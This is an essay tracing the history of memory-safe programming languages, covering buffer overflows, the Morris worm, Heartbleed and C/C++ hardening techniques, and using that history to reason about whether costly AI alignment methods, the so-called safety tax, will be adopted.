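# The slow adoption of memory-safe programming languages and what it suggests about adopting costly AI safety methods

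## What memory safety is and what it has to do with AI safety

Memory safety means that a program can read and write only the memory it is entitled to use, and only while that memory is still set aside for that use. Java, Go, Python, Swift and Rust guarantee this for ordinary code. C (1972) and C++ (1985) do not, and most operating systems, browsers and device firmware are written largely in them. The resulting memory bugs make up a large share of serious security holes, according to figures collected in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, which Bob Lord wrote while advising the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Microsoft attributes about 70% of the vulnerabilities it catalogues each year to memory bugs, and the Chromium browser project attributes about 70% of its serious security bugs to them. Google's Project Zero team examined 58 flaws that attackers had exploited in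 a single year before anyone reported them to the maker, and found that 39 (67%) were memory bugs. The Microsoft and Chromium figures come from very large C and C++ codebases, and software written mainly in Java or Python would have a different mix of bugs.

Safe languages existed for decades while most of this software stayed in C and C++. That history interests people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of their methods would make a system less capable, more expensive or later to reach the market, so it is unclear whether developers would adopt one that worked, or how soon. Engineers had a working remedy for memory safety problems that also had drawbacks, and their choices over half a century are on record.

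### A memory bug in three lines

A computer's memory is a long row of cells. Each cell holds one byte, a number from 0 to 255, and the cell's position in the row is its address. All the data a running program works with, such as a photograph or a bank balance, is stored in these cells. A variable is a name for a few neighbouring cells. A pointer is a variable that holds an address, which the program can use to find data stored elsewhere. An array is a series of equal-sized elements stored one after another. A buffer is a stretch of memory, often an array, that holds data on its way in or out, such as a password someone has just typed.

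Here is a faulty fragment of C:

```c
int scores[100];
int is_admin = 0;
scores[100] = 1;
```

The first line reserves room for an array of a hundred whole numbers. The second creates a variable that records whether the current user is an administrator, where 0 means no. C counts elements from 0, so the array runs from `scores[0]` to `scores[99]`, and the third line writes to an element that does not exist.

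Suppose the array begins at address 5000 and each whole number takes four bytes. The compiler, the program that turns C into machine instructions, translates `scores[i]` into the address 5000 + 4 × i. Element 99 therefore fills addresses 5396 to 5399. For i = 100 the address is 5400, and if the compiler has put `is_admin` there, the program stores a 1 in `is_admin`, which makes the user an administrator without producing an error message.

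The "if" matters because the C standard does not define what happens in this situation. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the effect of such undefined behaviour depends on the compiler and the hardware. On another machine there might be a gap after the array, and the same line would do no visible harm for years. A good compiler would warn about an index as plain as this one, but in real programs the index is usually set while the program runs, from the length of a file or network message, so the compiler has nothing to warn about.

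That is also how attackers can exploit the bug. CSET's example is a program that copies a user's text into a fixed region of memory without first checking the text's length. Anyone who sends a text that is too long controls what is written to the memory cells beyond that region. Those cells may hold a variable like `is_admin`, or one that records whether a user has logged in, which is the example in *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026). They may also hold the address of the instructions the processor will run after its current task. An attacker who replaces that address chooses what the machine does next. Computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, so the attacker's own input could, at least before later defences, serve as the instructions. Finding a usable bug takes more patience than insight. *Software Memory Safety* (2023), from the US National Security Agency (NSA),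 describes how attackers feed a program masses of odd inputs until one crashes it, then study the crash to learn what a carefully built input could do.

Reading past the end of a buffer can be as damaging as writing past it. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in a widely used cryptographic library, let outsiders read memory that held secrets.

### Errors of place and errors of time

All of the bugs so far are spatial errors, in which the program accesses an address outside the bounds of the object it meant to use. In a temporal error, the program uses an address that was once valid but no longer is. A program requests memory as it runs and frees it when finished, after which the same memory can be reused for something else. For example, a program might close a document and free its memory while another part of the program still keeps a pointer to it. If the freed memory now holds someone's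 account details, writing a line of the document through the old pointer will alter the account. Programmers call this a use-after-free. *DualGuard* (2026) also counts as temporal errors any use of uninitialised values, which are whatever the previous use of the memory left there.

A bounds check doesn't prevent every use-after-free, because the write may fall within the old pointer's bounds. Complete protection requires preventing both out-of-bounds and use-after-free errors, and *AutoSOUP* (2026) gives a definition that covers both. Every access must go to properly allocated memory, stay within the bounds of its object, and happen during that object's lifetime. Definitions differ on whether memory safety also rules out race conditions, in which two parts of a program access the same data and the result depends on which gets there first. *Software Memory Safety* includes them, but lists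 of memory-safe languages generally include Go and Java, which permit some races and limit the damage.

### Three ways for a language to prevent them

The first is to check at run time. The program stores each array's length beside the array and compares every index with it before using the index. In the fragment above, the check would fail because 100 is not less than 100, and the program would halt with `is_admin` still at 0. (Halting can be serious in a pacemaker or an aircraft, but nobody has taken control of the program.) This adds a comparison to each access that the compiler cannot prove safe in advance, and a busy program may make billions of accesses. C pointers are harder to check because a bare address doesn't include a length. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reviews schemes that record a lower and an upper limit for every pointer and test each use against them.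 These schemes can give complete spatial safety, but they cause compatibility problems with existing compiled code.

Garbage collection prevents temporal errors, in which a program uses memory that has already been freed. The programmer never frees memory. Instead, a collector that runs alongside the program finds the objects the program can still reach through its pointers and reclaims the rest. It keeps every object that a pointer in use refers to, so no pointer outlives its target. Java, Go and Python all work this way. The search takes processor time and may interrupt the program at awkward moments, and dead objects occupy memory until the collector reclaims them. *Veloxity* (2026), a paper on drone firmware, calls the performance penalty significant, especially on devices with little memory.

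A language can also leave the work to the compiler, which rejects any program that breaks rules designed to exclude the error. The compiled program then doesn't need to check for that error as it runs. The burden falls on the programmer instead, and the NSA warns that in the strictest languages, just getting a program to compile may take considerable work. The compiler also inevitably rejects some programs that would have run correctly.

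Real languages mix these methods. Java combines bounds checks with garbage collection. Rust prevents temporal errors with compiler rules about which part of a program owns each piece of memory, but it still checks array indices at run time, as *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (2026) describes. This is one reason it makes little sense to ask how much memory safety in general slows programs or adds to programmers' work. A Google white paper separates the classes of memory bug because the possible solutions differ, and so do their effects on speed and on the people writing the code.

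Every memory-safe language needs some way to call the operating system or old C libraries, and its safety guarantee doesn't cover those calls. In *Memory Safety is a Red Herring*, Steve Klabnik responds to a reader who asked on a web forum how Python can count as memory-safe when so much Python code is a thin wrapper around C. He answers that the label describes code written in Python itself. In his view, safe languages differ from unsafe ones because they are safe by default and visibly mark where the dangerous part begins. A programmer hunting a memory bug therefore knows where to start looking, whereas in C the bug could be anywhere in the program.

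### Running cost and switching cost

Bounds checks and garbage collectors impose a running cost on the software's owner, because they make the program slower or use more memory or energy each time it runs. The switching cost is the one-time cost of moving to the safer technology. The two costs have different remedies. A better compiler can cut the running cost for every user without reducing the switching cost for a firm with twenty million lines of C++.

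A hypothetical company that runs 10,000 servers and adopts a safety measure that uses 5% more processor time needs about 500 more servers for as long as the service lasts. If the business grows tenfold, so does this added cost. Retraining programmers and rewriting a component may cost far more, but the spending ends when the work is done.

Switching is hard for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the new language. According to the NSA, experienced programmers lose efficiency while they learn it, and new hires who already know it have to learn the firm's existing code and the field it serves. CSET also points to the billions of lines of C and C++ already written, the mature libraries for nearly every common task, and the shortage of experts to repair all that code. New code avoids some of these problems but still has to connect with the old.

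Both drawbacks should be compared with those of C. Careful C programmers write bounds checks by hand, and the NSA observes that these slow a program down much as a safe language's checks do. C also brings expenses that budgets seldom list, such as the weeks it can take to trace a crash. Lord adds that tools that search C code for memory bugs need people to run them and sift the results year after year, whereas code in a safe language stays memory-safe with no further work.

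A memory-safe language might well be cheaper over the life of a product, but firms might still decline it because the savings come late and much of the damage from a break-in falls on customers. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the newer protections' struggle to spread at scale to real costs, potential disruption and unclear market demand. Its writer was one of the 21 researchers behind a 2025 article calling for common standards.

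### The safety tax

AI researchers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost, or lost capability, of a safe AI system compared with the unsafe one that someone could build instead. ("Alignment" means getting a system to act in line with human intentions and values.) *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and dates it to 2019. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists his talk *Current work in AI alignment* under April 2020. It also lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add, so the concern is older than the term. Christiano distinguished between getting people to pay the tax, through persuasion or agreement among rivals, and making the tax smaller through research.

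Jan Leike, then head of alignment work at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort that go into alignment, including researchers' time and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike proposed to measure the performance tax by the extra computation the aligned model needs to get back to the level of the unaligned one. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better, it uses twice the computation, a tax of 100%. If it must produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the others, it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30%. (Leike wrote 40%; a reader of Leike's post on the forum LessWrong caught the slip.)

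The performance tax is a running cost. The other two resemble switching costs because the developer incurs them before release, but they may recur. Leike expects today's alignment techniques to stop working on sufficiently capable models. If he is right, developers would need new techniques, perhaps for every generation of models. By contrast, a team that has moved its code to a memory-safe language does not have to move it again when the program grows.

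How much tax is too much? Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can change supplier easily. Jensen and colleagues turned the problem into a formal model in which rival developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. A developer with performance $p$ who spends $X_s$ on safety achieves a safety level

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

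where $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how productive safety spending is. The exponent $\theta$ stands for the tax. When it is large, each gain in performance makes safety much more expensive to maintain. When it is zero or negative there is no conflict, as might happen with self-driving cars if buyers refuse unsafe ones. Better performance raises a developer's own chance of winning the race, while a disaster costs every player, and this gives each of them a motive to spend less on safety than all of them together would want. Economists call such a cost an externality. The model works with assumed values of $\theta$, so it shows how the incentive operates and leaves open how strong it is in practice.

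In an extreme example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider a rule that nobody may build anything more capable than the AI of 2010. It would prevent catastrophe, but it is unworkable because many developers would ignore it rather than forgo such large benefits. They then sort seven existing or proposed techniques by their likely tax. Training on human ratings, which companies already use widely, scores low because it makes models more useful as well as better behaved, so firms would want it anyway. Two proposals score high: training a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own, and building up a system's abilities only through tasks that a human has broken into parts. Dung and Mai judge that private laboratories probably will not adopt either, for fear of falling behind. They call their analysis exploratory, but if their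 estimates are roughly right, the low-tax techniques share most of their weaknesses with one another, and adoption is mainly in doubt for the high-tax ones.

### What one case can tell

The history of memory safety is a single case, but it can challenge the belief that a safety method will spread simply because it works, since systems programmers kept using C for decades. It can also show in some detail what affects adoption, because three changes came at different times: the runtime overhead of memory safety fell, switching languages became easier, and governments began to press for change.

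The history of memory-safe languages can't be used to estimate how fast costly safety methods spread. People interested in AI picked this case partly because adoption took so long, and they would have been less interested in a technology that engineers adopted in three years. The two fields also differ in ways that could make AI safety methods spread faster or slower. Memory safety required millions of programmers and thousands of firms to change their habits, while a handful of companies build the most capable AI models and replace them within months, which should make a new method quicker to introduce. But a compiler can reject a faulty line of code immediately, whereas no comparable test can certify that an AI system is safe, and a company that doubts whether a method works has one more reason not to pay for it.

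## 1960 to 2014: safe languages spread in applications but not in systems software

Bounds checks are almost as old as high-level programming languages. In August 1960 Tony Hoare joined a small British computer manufacturer, a division of Elliott Brothers, which soon asked him to design a language for its next machine. He and his colleagues instead implemented ALGOL 60, which an international committee had recently published, and the company delivered the compiler in mid-1963. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) said his first principle was security, meaning that any program the compiler accepted should give either a result or an error message that made sense in terms of the program as written. Compiled programs therefore checked every array index against the array's upper and lower bounds each time they used it. ALGOL 60 had no pointers and no way to free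 memory by hand, so this check prevented most of the memory bugs that C would later allow.

Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks in finished programs to make them run faster. All of them said no, because they knew how often index errors occurred in programs already in use. Hoare said that language designers and users still had not learned this lesson in 1980, and that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such a precaution would long have been illegal.

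The story comes from Hoare's memory of a small firm's customers, who had already used the checks for years when he asked them. The same customers wanted to relax another safeguard, ALGOL's rule that a programmer must declare every variable, which catches misspelt names. Hoare passed on their request in 1963, but the committee in charge of the language refused. Perhaps the customers valued the bounds checks because they had seen them catch errors, but thought of declarations mainly as extra typing.

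Elliott did not write its own systems software in ALGOL. Hoare's team designed the compiler in ALGOL 60 but then translated it by hand into machine code. The company planned to write the rest of the machine's operating software in assembly language, a readable notation for the processor's own instructions that has no checks. Systems software and customers' programs shared a scarce main memory, and the project failed because nobody had planned how to divide it. The software filled the memory and left no room for the customers' programs. A new compiler, which had to move data to and from a slower store, processed two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the old one. Elliott abandoned more than thirty man-years of work.

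### The attack was on record by 1972

In 1972 James P. Anderson completed the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes his account of an operating system that copied data between its own memory and a user's without properly checking the addresses. A user could overwrite part of the operating system with his own instructions and "seize control of the machine". The attack in the first section of this history works the same way, with an outsider's input replacing something the program relies on.

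Anderson's study also describes a break-in at a Honeywell computer that limited ordinary users to BASIC and a cut-down FORTRAN. The FORTRAN system checked array references, at least in the main program, so the testers could not escape by writing past the end of an array. But FORTRAN also had a statement that jumped to a location stored in a variable, and the compiler did not distinguish such a variable from an ordinary number. The testers filled an array with machine instructions, put a suitable number in a variable and jumped into the array. The study therefore set out stricter requirements for a system that confines users to high-level languages: it should keep code apart from data, and check every reference to data, every jump and every transfer of input. This is close to a modern definition of memory safety, with control over jumps added.

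The study also describes both kinds of cost. Erasing memory between users would have stopped each user from reading what earlier users had left there, but it took processor time that most users were unwilling to pay for. The panel also thought that replacing the existing computers and their applications was not feasible, then or in the foreseeable future. Nevertheless, it considered patching known faults one at a time futile.

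Engineers who entered the field later could reasonably have thought the matter was settled. In *Algol68 vs. C at Bell Labs*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, Cheswick (2016) recalled that by 1980 he considered Hoare's first principle "an obvious given". *Type safety, undefined behaviour, and us* (sicpers.info) cites a 1974 review that praised a 1967 language for qualities C lacked, and concludes that programmers had already solved C's problems while C was still in development.

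### Why C won in systems software

Systems software was written in safer languages before C existed. In the early 1960s, the Burroughs Corporation wrote the operating system of its B5000 computer in a form of ALGOL. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix at Bell Labs, had earlier worked on Multics, a large operating system written mainly in the language PL/I. A PL/I string has a declared maximum length, and a program that copies a long string into a shorter one cuts off the excess. A C string is a row of bytes that ends with a zero, and the usual copying routine continues until it reaches the zero, even if the destination is too small. A careless C programmer can therefore cause an overflow with one ordinary line, which would take deliberate effort in PL/I.

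But Unix ran on much smaller machines than Multics, with a few dozen kilobytes of memory in its early years. The usual alternative on such machines was assembly language. C was a large improvement because it was easier to read and its programs could be moved to a different processor. The absence of bounds checks also made C simple to implement. The compiler could translate an array access into a multiplication and an addition, without storing the array's length. Once Thompson and Ritchie had rewritten Unix in C, writing a C compiler for a new machine was a good part of the work of moving Unix to it.

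Security mattered less in this setting than it would later, because few people who could reach a Unix machine had a reason to attack it. The designers of Unix expected users who wanted to work together, and the ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet, admitted only government bodies, research laboratories and universities.

Universities then spread both Unix and C. An antitrust settlement of 1956 kept AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, out of the computer business, so it licensed Unix to universities cheaply and with its source code. In *This, Too, Shall Pass*, Alec Muffett, who has worked in computer security since 1988, recalls computer science departments full of machines from Sun Microsystems, which ran Unix. Students took what they knew to Wall Street, and Sun prospered. When Sun later gave up its sales to education, students grew up with Linux and Windows and took those into industry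 instead. On this account, engineers' choice of technology depends more on what they used as students than on a comparison of merits.

Muffett also recommends an essay by the Lisp programmer Richard Gabriel, who asked around 1990 why Unix and C had beaten systems that he considered better designed. Gabriel described a style of design, which he associated with MIT, in which designers insist on a correct and consistent product even if it is difficult to build. He contrasted it with a style he called "worse is better" and associated with Unix, in which designers keep the implementation simple and leave awkward cases to the user. The simple product is ready sooner and runs on cheap machines, so it gains users, who learn to live with its faults. Once it has enough users, improving it becomes worthwhile. By the time the better design is ready, its potential users have already adopted the simpler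 product.

Gabriel's argument fits C's arrays well, since leaving out the length made the compiler simpler and left programmers to keep track of it themselves. It is weaker as a general law, because he based it on systems that had succeeded, and plenty of simple, faulty products disappeared. Gabriel also predicted that popular systems would improve once they had spread. C did improve in other ways, but fixing its arrays and pointers would have broken the code that had made it popular.

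The limits of small machines help explain why programmers chose C in the 1970s, but they explain less about why programmers still chose it in the 2000s, when computers had thousands of times as much memory. Graydon Hoare, who began the Rust language (and is no relation of Tony Hoare), wrote on his journal, graydon2, in 2025 that safe compiled languages had existed for a long time, but some developers would not give up the speed and low memory use of C and C++. He found this strange, since the gap between C and the fastest safe language had never been especially large, and was much smaller than the difference between one generation of hardware and the next. But the gap never closed. Faster processors helped C programs as much as safe ones, so a developer competing on speed could make the same case for C in every decade.

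Stephen Kell, a programming languages and operating systems researcher, doubts that speed is the essential reason. In *Some Were Meant for C* (2017), he argues that C's lasting strength is that it lets programmers build parts that communicate with the rest of a system. A C program can read a data structure that a device or another program has laid out in memory, and nearly every other language has some way to call C. Languages such as Java, by contrast, are designed mainly to work with code and data that they manage themselves. If Kell is right, a safe language as fast as C would still have failed in systems software unless it could also work with existing C code. The two explanations may hold for different software, with speed mattering most in a video decoder and communication in a device driver.

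Some programmers also see the lack of checks as an advantage. Hackaday's *TrapC* (2025), which is sceptical of the campaign for memory safety, notes that people who write drivers and software for small devices often use unions, which let the same bytes be read as different types of data. The article defends the freedom to do this as a deliberate choice by the designers of C++.

Unions need not be unsafe. A language can store a tag beside the data to record which type it currently holds, and require the program to check the tag first. Without that check, a program may treat a number as an address and write wherever the number happens to point. Another post on graydon2 traces how designers lost this feature. Mesa, a language from the Xerox research centre in California, had safe unions. Niklaus Wirth spent a sabbatical there, admired Mesa and took many of its ideas home to his own language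 Modula-2, but he kept the faulty unions of his earlier language, Pascal. Bjarne Stroustrup knew the safe version from the language Simula and left it out of C++ because he preferred another mechanism. Neither decision had anything to do with the running cost of a check. (Ada, a safer language that the US Defense Department commissioned and for a time required, was one more alternative that most systems programmers passed over.)

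### Java, C# and the price of garbage collection

Business software, by contrast, moved to memory-safe languages. Sun released Java in 1995, and Microsoft announced C# in 2000. Both languages check array bounds and use a garbage collector. By the 2000s, a programmer could spend a career working on payroll systems or online shops without writing any C.

These languages offered other benefits besides safety. A Java compiler produces instructions for a virtual machine, a program that imitates a standard computer, so a company could run the same compiled program on any hardware that had a version of the virtual machine. Java and C# came with large libraries for networks, databases and graphics. Their syntax resembled C's, which made switching easier for C programmers. Garbage collection spared programmers from deciding when to free each object, and from long searches for the cause of a crash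 when they got it wrong. Safety was necessary for one early use of Java, small programs inside web pages, because the browser ran code from strangers.

Companies seem to have moved to Java mostly for benefits other than safety. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's work, more than two decades earlier, on translating programs from the old business language COBOL into Java. The main aims were to modernise the platform and make the code easier to maintain, and security was a lesser concern. This is one company's programme, but it suggests that a safety measure can spread quickly when it comes with things customers already want. Web languages such as PHP, Python and JavaScript spread in much the same way, because people could get a page working in an afternoon.

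Memory-safe languages removed one large class of flaws from business software, but the software was still not secure, because attackers made more use of other flaws. Muffett remembers hearing that Java could never be unsafe, and he has watched one kind of injection attack replace another. Bounds checks don't prevent SQL injection, for example, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and a badly written program passes it to the database as an instruction.

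Garbage collection has a running cost that depends heavily on how much spare memory a program has. Suppose that the objects a program can still reach occupy $L$ bytes and that the program has $kL$ bytes in total. After each collection it can allocate $(k-1)L$ bytes before the memory fills up again. The collector then has to trace the $L$ bytes of reachable data, at a cost of $c$ per byte. The cost of collection for each byte allocated is therefore

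$$\frac{cL}{(k-1)L} = \frac{c}{k-1}$$

Garbage collection takes $c$ of processor time per byte when the program has twice the minimum memory, $c/2$ with three times the minimum, $c/4$ with five times, and $2c$ with only one and a half times. Real collectors do better than this simple model, for instance by checking recently created objects most often, since the program soon abandons most of them. But the owner still has to choose between using more memory and using more processor time. On graydon2, Graydon Hoare puts the typical requirement at 1.5 to 2 times the memory.

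Server owners could usually afford more memory, and a program that answers web requests spends much of its time waiting for a database or a network anyway. Most customers would not notice a pause of a twentieth of a second. The company that bought the memory also saved on its programmers' time, so the cost and the benefit fell within the same budget.

Kernels, the central part of an operating system, were different. Microsoft (2019) stated the usual view that kernels and networking software cannot use anything as heavy as a garbage collector. A kernel has to respond to hardware within a fraction of a millisecond, and a collector may interrupt it at the wrong moment. Any extra memory the collector uses is unavailable to every program on the machine. The kernel also allocates memory to everything else, so part of it would have to run before its own collector could work.

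Browser makers had weaker technical reasons to avoid memory-safe languages, but stronger commercial ones. A browser that redraws the screen sixty times a second has less than 17 milliseconds for each frame, so users can see a long pause for garbage collection. Browser makers also cannot add memory to their customers' computers, and reviewers compare browsers on speed. As a result, web developers wrote in JavaScript, a memory-safe language with a garbage collector, while the engine that ran their code and had to cope with hostile pages was written in C++.

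The claim that kernels could not tolerate the overhead of a safe language was overstated. In the 2000s, Microsoft researchers built Singularity, a working experimental operating system written mostly in an extended version of C#. Microsoft never turned it into a product. Existing Windows applications and drivers would not have run on it unchanged, so switching would have taken an enormous amount of work even if Singularity had no runtime overhead.

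### Safe dialects of C

Two research projects of the early 2000s tried to spare programmers the work of switching languages by making C itself safe. CCured, from the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed how an existing C program used each pointer. If the program only used a pointer to reach a single object, checking that the pointer was not null might be enough. If the program used the pointer to step through an array, CCured stored the array's bounds with the pointer and checked each access. It kept still more information for pointers that the program converted between unrelated types. A garbage collector dealt with freed memory.

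In the best case, a programmer could keep most of the old code, but problems arose when the program exchanged data with code that CCured had not compiled. A pointer with bounds takes up more space than a plain address, so a data structure that contains one has a different layout, and an ordinary C library would misread it. Programmers had to write wrappers to convert the data in both directions. If Kell is right that C's main strength is how easily its programs share data with other code, this was a serious loss.

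Cyclone, which researchers at AT&T and Cornell University developed, required more work from programmers. It looked like C, but programmers had to mark which pointers could be empty, which ones carried bounds and, in some cases, which region of memory a pointer referred to. The compiler rejected a program if a pointer might outlive its region. This moved some of the safety checking from run time to compile time, but programmers had to edit old programs by hand to convert them.

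Neither dialect entered general use. John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, kept asking why, given that memory bugs were so expensive and researchers had produced several remedies. His *Why Isn't C Memory Safe Yet?* cites measurements of a different scheme, baggy bounds checking. It cut the number of requests the Apache web server could handle by 8% and made a standard set of computing-heavy programs take 60% longer. The checks slowed Apache less because it spends much of its time waiting. A firm with 10,000 servers that lost 8% of its capacity would need about 870 more to handle the same traffic. The scheme also did not prevent use-after-free errors.

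Regehr's *Memory Safe C/C++* lists possible explanations. The slowdown might do more harm than the vulnerabilities. Or it might do less, but people acted as though it did more because the slowdown is immediate and break-ins come later. The tools might crash or raise false alarms. Or the cause might be inertia. The figure for computing-heavy programs gives some support to the first explanation, but an 8% slowdown on a web server is hardly ruinous. For such software the second and third explanations seem more likely, together with a market failure, since customers bear much of the damage from break-ins. Firms that adopted a research compiler also had to trust that somebody would maintain it for the decades their code would be in use.

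In 1999 John Boyland published a paper on controlling which parts of a program may hold a pointer to the same data, and used the word "borrow" for temporary access. According to graydon2, Boyland's work influenced Cyclone's designers, and both his work and Cyclone influenced the rules Rust uses to prevent use-after-free errors.

### The Morris worm and Heartbleed

In November 1988, sixteen years after Anderson's study, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself from one internet-connected computer to the next. One way it got in was through the finger service, which reported who was using a machine. The service set aside 512 bytes for a request and read it with `gets`, a C library function that reads to the end of the line without checking whether it fits. The worm sent a longer line, and the excess overwrote the address where the program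 would continue, so that the processor ran instructions contained in the request itself. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) calls this the first large-scale memory-safety incident.

A court convicted Morris, and the US Defense Department's research agency set up the CERT Coordination Center to organise responses to future attacks. Programmers fixed the finger service. C's library already had a safer function, `fgets`, which takes the size of the buffer, but the C standard kept `gets` until 2011. Buffer overflows became the most common type of security vulnerability of the 1990s, and CERT's first six warnings of 2002 were all about them.

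Changes to operating systems and compilers also came slowly. The first of these protections made it harder to run instructions placed in a buffer, and Laramore and colleagues date it to a 1997 proposal for Linux. Shostack + Friends Blog credits a 1996 tutorial in which a writer called Aleph One openly explained the attack, and argues that earlier secrecy had delayed the defences. The dates fit, but researchers had publicly analysed the worm soon after it spread. Perhaps the tutorial mattered because it taught so many people to write such attacks that software makers could no longer treat them as rare.

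The worm is an imperfect test of whether a disaster makes programmers switch languages. It also guessed passwords and used a debugging feature in a mail program, so C was only partly to blame. The C flaw it exploited could be fixed in a few minutes by replacing one call to `gets`, and a Unix programmer who wanted to abandon C in 1988 had few practical alternatives.

Heartbleed is a fairer test because safe languages were already widely used in business software when researchers disclosed it in April 2014. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a C library that encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. Two computers with an encrypted connection can exchange "heartbeat" messages to confirm that the connection is still open. One sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent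 one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server copied that byte and the next 63,999 bytes of its memory into the reply, which a bounds check would have prevented. The leaked bytes could include passwords or the private key that proved the site's identity. The attacker could repeat the request without crashing the server or, normally, leaving anything unusual in its logs.

People did criticize C. In the same month, a cryptography mailing list had a thread called *It's all K&R's fault*, named for Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie, who wrote the standard book on C. One contributor recalled a time when software makers promised customers that they would "preserve your investment". They added internet connections to products designed for small, closed office networks and kept the old features without adding the protection that being online required.

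Most of the practical response concerned people and money. OpenSSL had depended on a handful of overworked developers, and large technology companies now agreed to fund it and similar projects. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system made their own version, LibreSSL, and removed a lot of old code from it. Google made another, BoringSSL. All three libraries remained in C. Thousands of programs, on machines from large servers to home routers, already called OpenSSL through its C interface. A replacement written in Java or Go would have had to match that interface and bring a garbage collector into each program.

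## 1998 to 2026: protections added to C and C++ without changing the language

Because most systems software stayed in C and C++, engineers looked for ways to make memory bugs rarer or harder to exploit. By 2014 a typical server had several such protections, but none could have stopped Heartbleed. Their designers mainly wanted to keep attackers from taking control of a program, and Heartbleed only leaked data.

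Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), compared these protections by dividing an attack into steps. First, a pointer leaves the bounds of its object or outlives it, and the program reads or writes through that pointer. An attacker who wants control must then change an address that the program will jump to, know which address to put there, and wait for the program to use it. Finally, that address must hold useful code for the processor to run. Memory safety stops the attack at the first step, while most partial protections block a later one.

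### What the protections do and what they leave open

When a program calls a function, it usually stores the return address, where it should continue afterwards, near the function's variables. The Morris worm overwrote a return address. In 1998, researchers introduced the stack canary, a secret number that the compiler places between the variables and the return address. An overflow that runs from a buffer to the return address also changes the canary, which the program checks before the function returns. This adds less than 1% to running time, and programmers only have to recompile their code. But the canary protects only return addresses, and it doesn't detect a write that lands directly on its target, for example through a wrong array index.

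With non-executable memory, the processor does not run anything from areas marked as data, so an attacker can no longer send instructions as input and have the machine run them. The check is built into the hardware and adds almost no overhead. Attackers responded by reusing instructions already in the program, in an order its programmers never intended. Browsers also need an exception, because they translate JavaScript into machine instructions while a page is open.

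Address randomization makes reuse harder by loading the parts of a program at different addresses each time it starts, so that an attacker doesn't know where the useful instructions are. But a bug that lets an attacker read memory can reveal those addresses. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that used such leaks to get past both randomization and non-executable memory in Firefox, Internet Explorer and other common software.

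With control-flow integrity, the compiler works out in advance where each jump in the program may go, and the program checks the destination before it jumps. The lists of permitted destinations are usually broad because the compiler can't always tell which function the programmer meant, so an attacker may still be able to divert the program to a permitted but wrong one. The check also doesn't help if the attacker never alters a jump. In the three-line example at the start of this history, the faulty write changed `is_admin` and the program then ran exactly as written, so none of the four protections described so far would have detected the error.

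Sandboxing limits what an attacker can do after taking over part of a program. Chrome displays web pages in separate processes with few permissions, so an attacker who controls one process needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Developers have to divide a sandboxed program into parts that exchange messages, which is much more work than recompiling it.

Developers use fuzzing to test a program by running it on many odd inputs, as attackers do, and looking for crashes. They often add a tool that checks memory accesses during the test. According to Szekeres and colleagues, one popular tool slows programs by 73% and another about tenfold. Developers accept the slowdown because their customers never run the slow version. But fuzzing finds only the bugs that some test input triggers.

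Dan Wallach, a programme manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, included all of these except canaries in a list of twelve measures headed "We've tried everything!" The list, from his slides *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, also includes developer training and coding guidelines.

### The 2013 survey and its price limit

Szekeres and colleagues recorded how much each technique slowed programs down and whether anyone used it in practice. The table gives a selection. Write integrity testing restricts each write to the objects it may reach according to an analysis of the program. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of return addresses elsewhere in memory. SoftBound with CETS tracks the bounds and lifetime of every pointer and is the only entry in the table that gives complete memory safety.

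| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | Widely used in 2013 | Compatibility problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes | Programs that generate code as they run |
| Address randomization, libraries only | 0% | 0% | Yes | Code must be movable |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes | None |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No | Error handling |
| Write integrity testing | 10% | 25% | No | Existing libraries |
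| Address randomization, whole program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No | Code must be movable |
| Control-flow integrity (original version) | 16% | 45% | No | Existing libraries |
| Baggy bounds checking | 60% | 127% | No | None |
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | No | Existing libraries |

The survey concluded that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%, and the rules of a Microsoft prize contest for new defences reflected that view. Most of the overhead figures come from the techniques' own developers, who measured them on different machines with compute-heavy test programs, and the survey describes them as rough estimates.

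The 10% figure is the closest this history comes to a measured limit on acceptable slowdown, but the data don't fix it very precisely. The techniques in wide use all slowed programs by less than 1% on average, and the smallest slowdown among the unused techniques in the table was 5%. The real limit in 2013 could therefore have been well under 10%, and the survey says elsewhere that only techniques with negligible overhead were in use.

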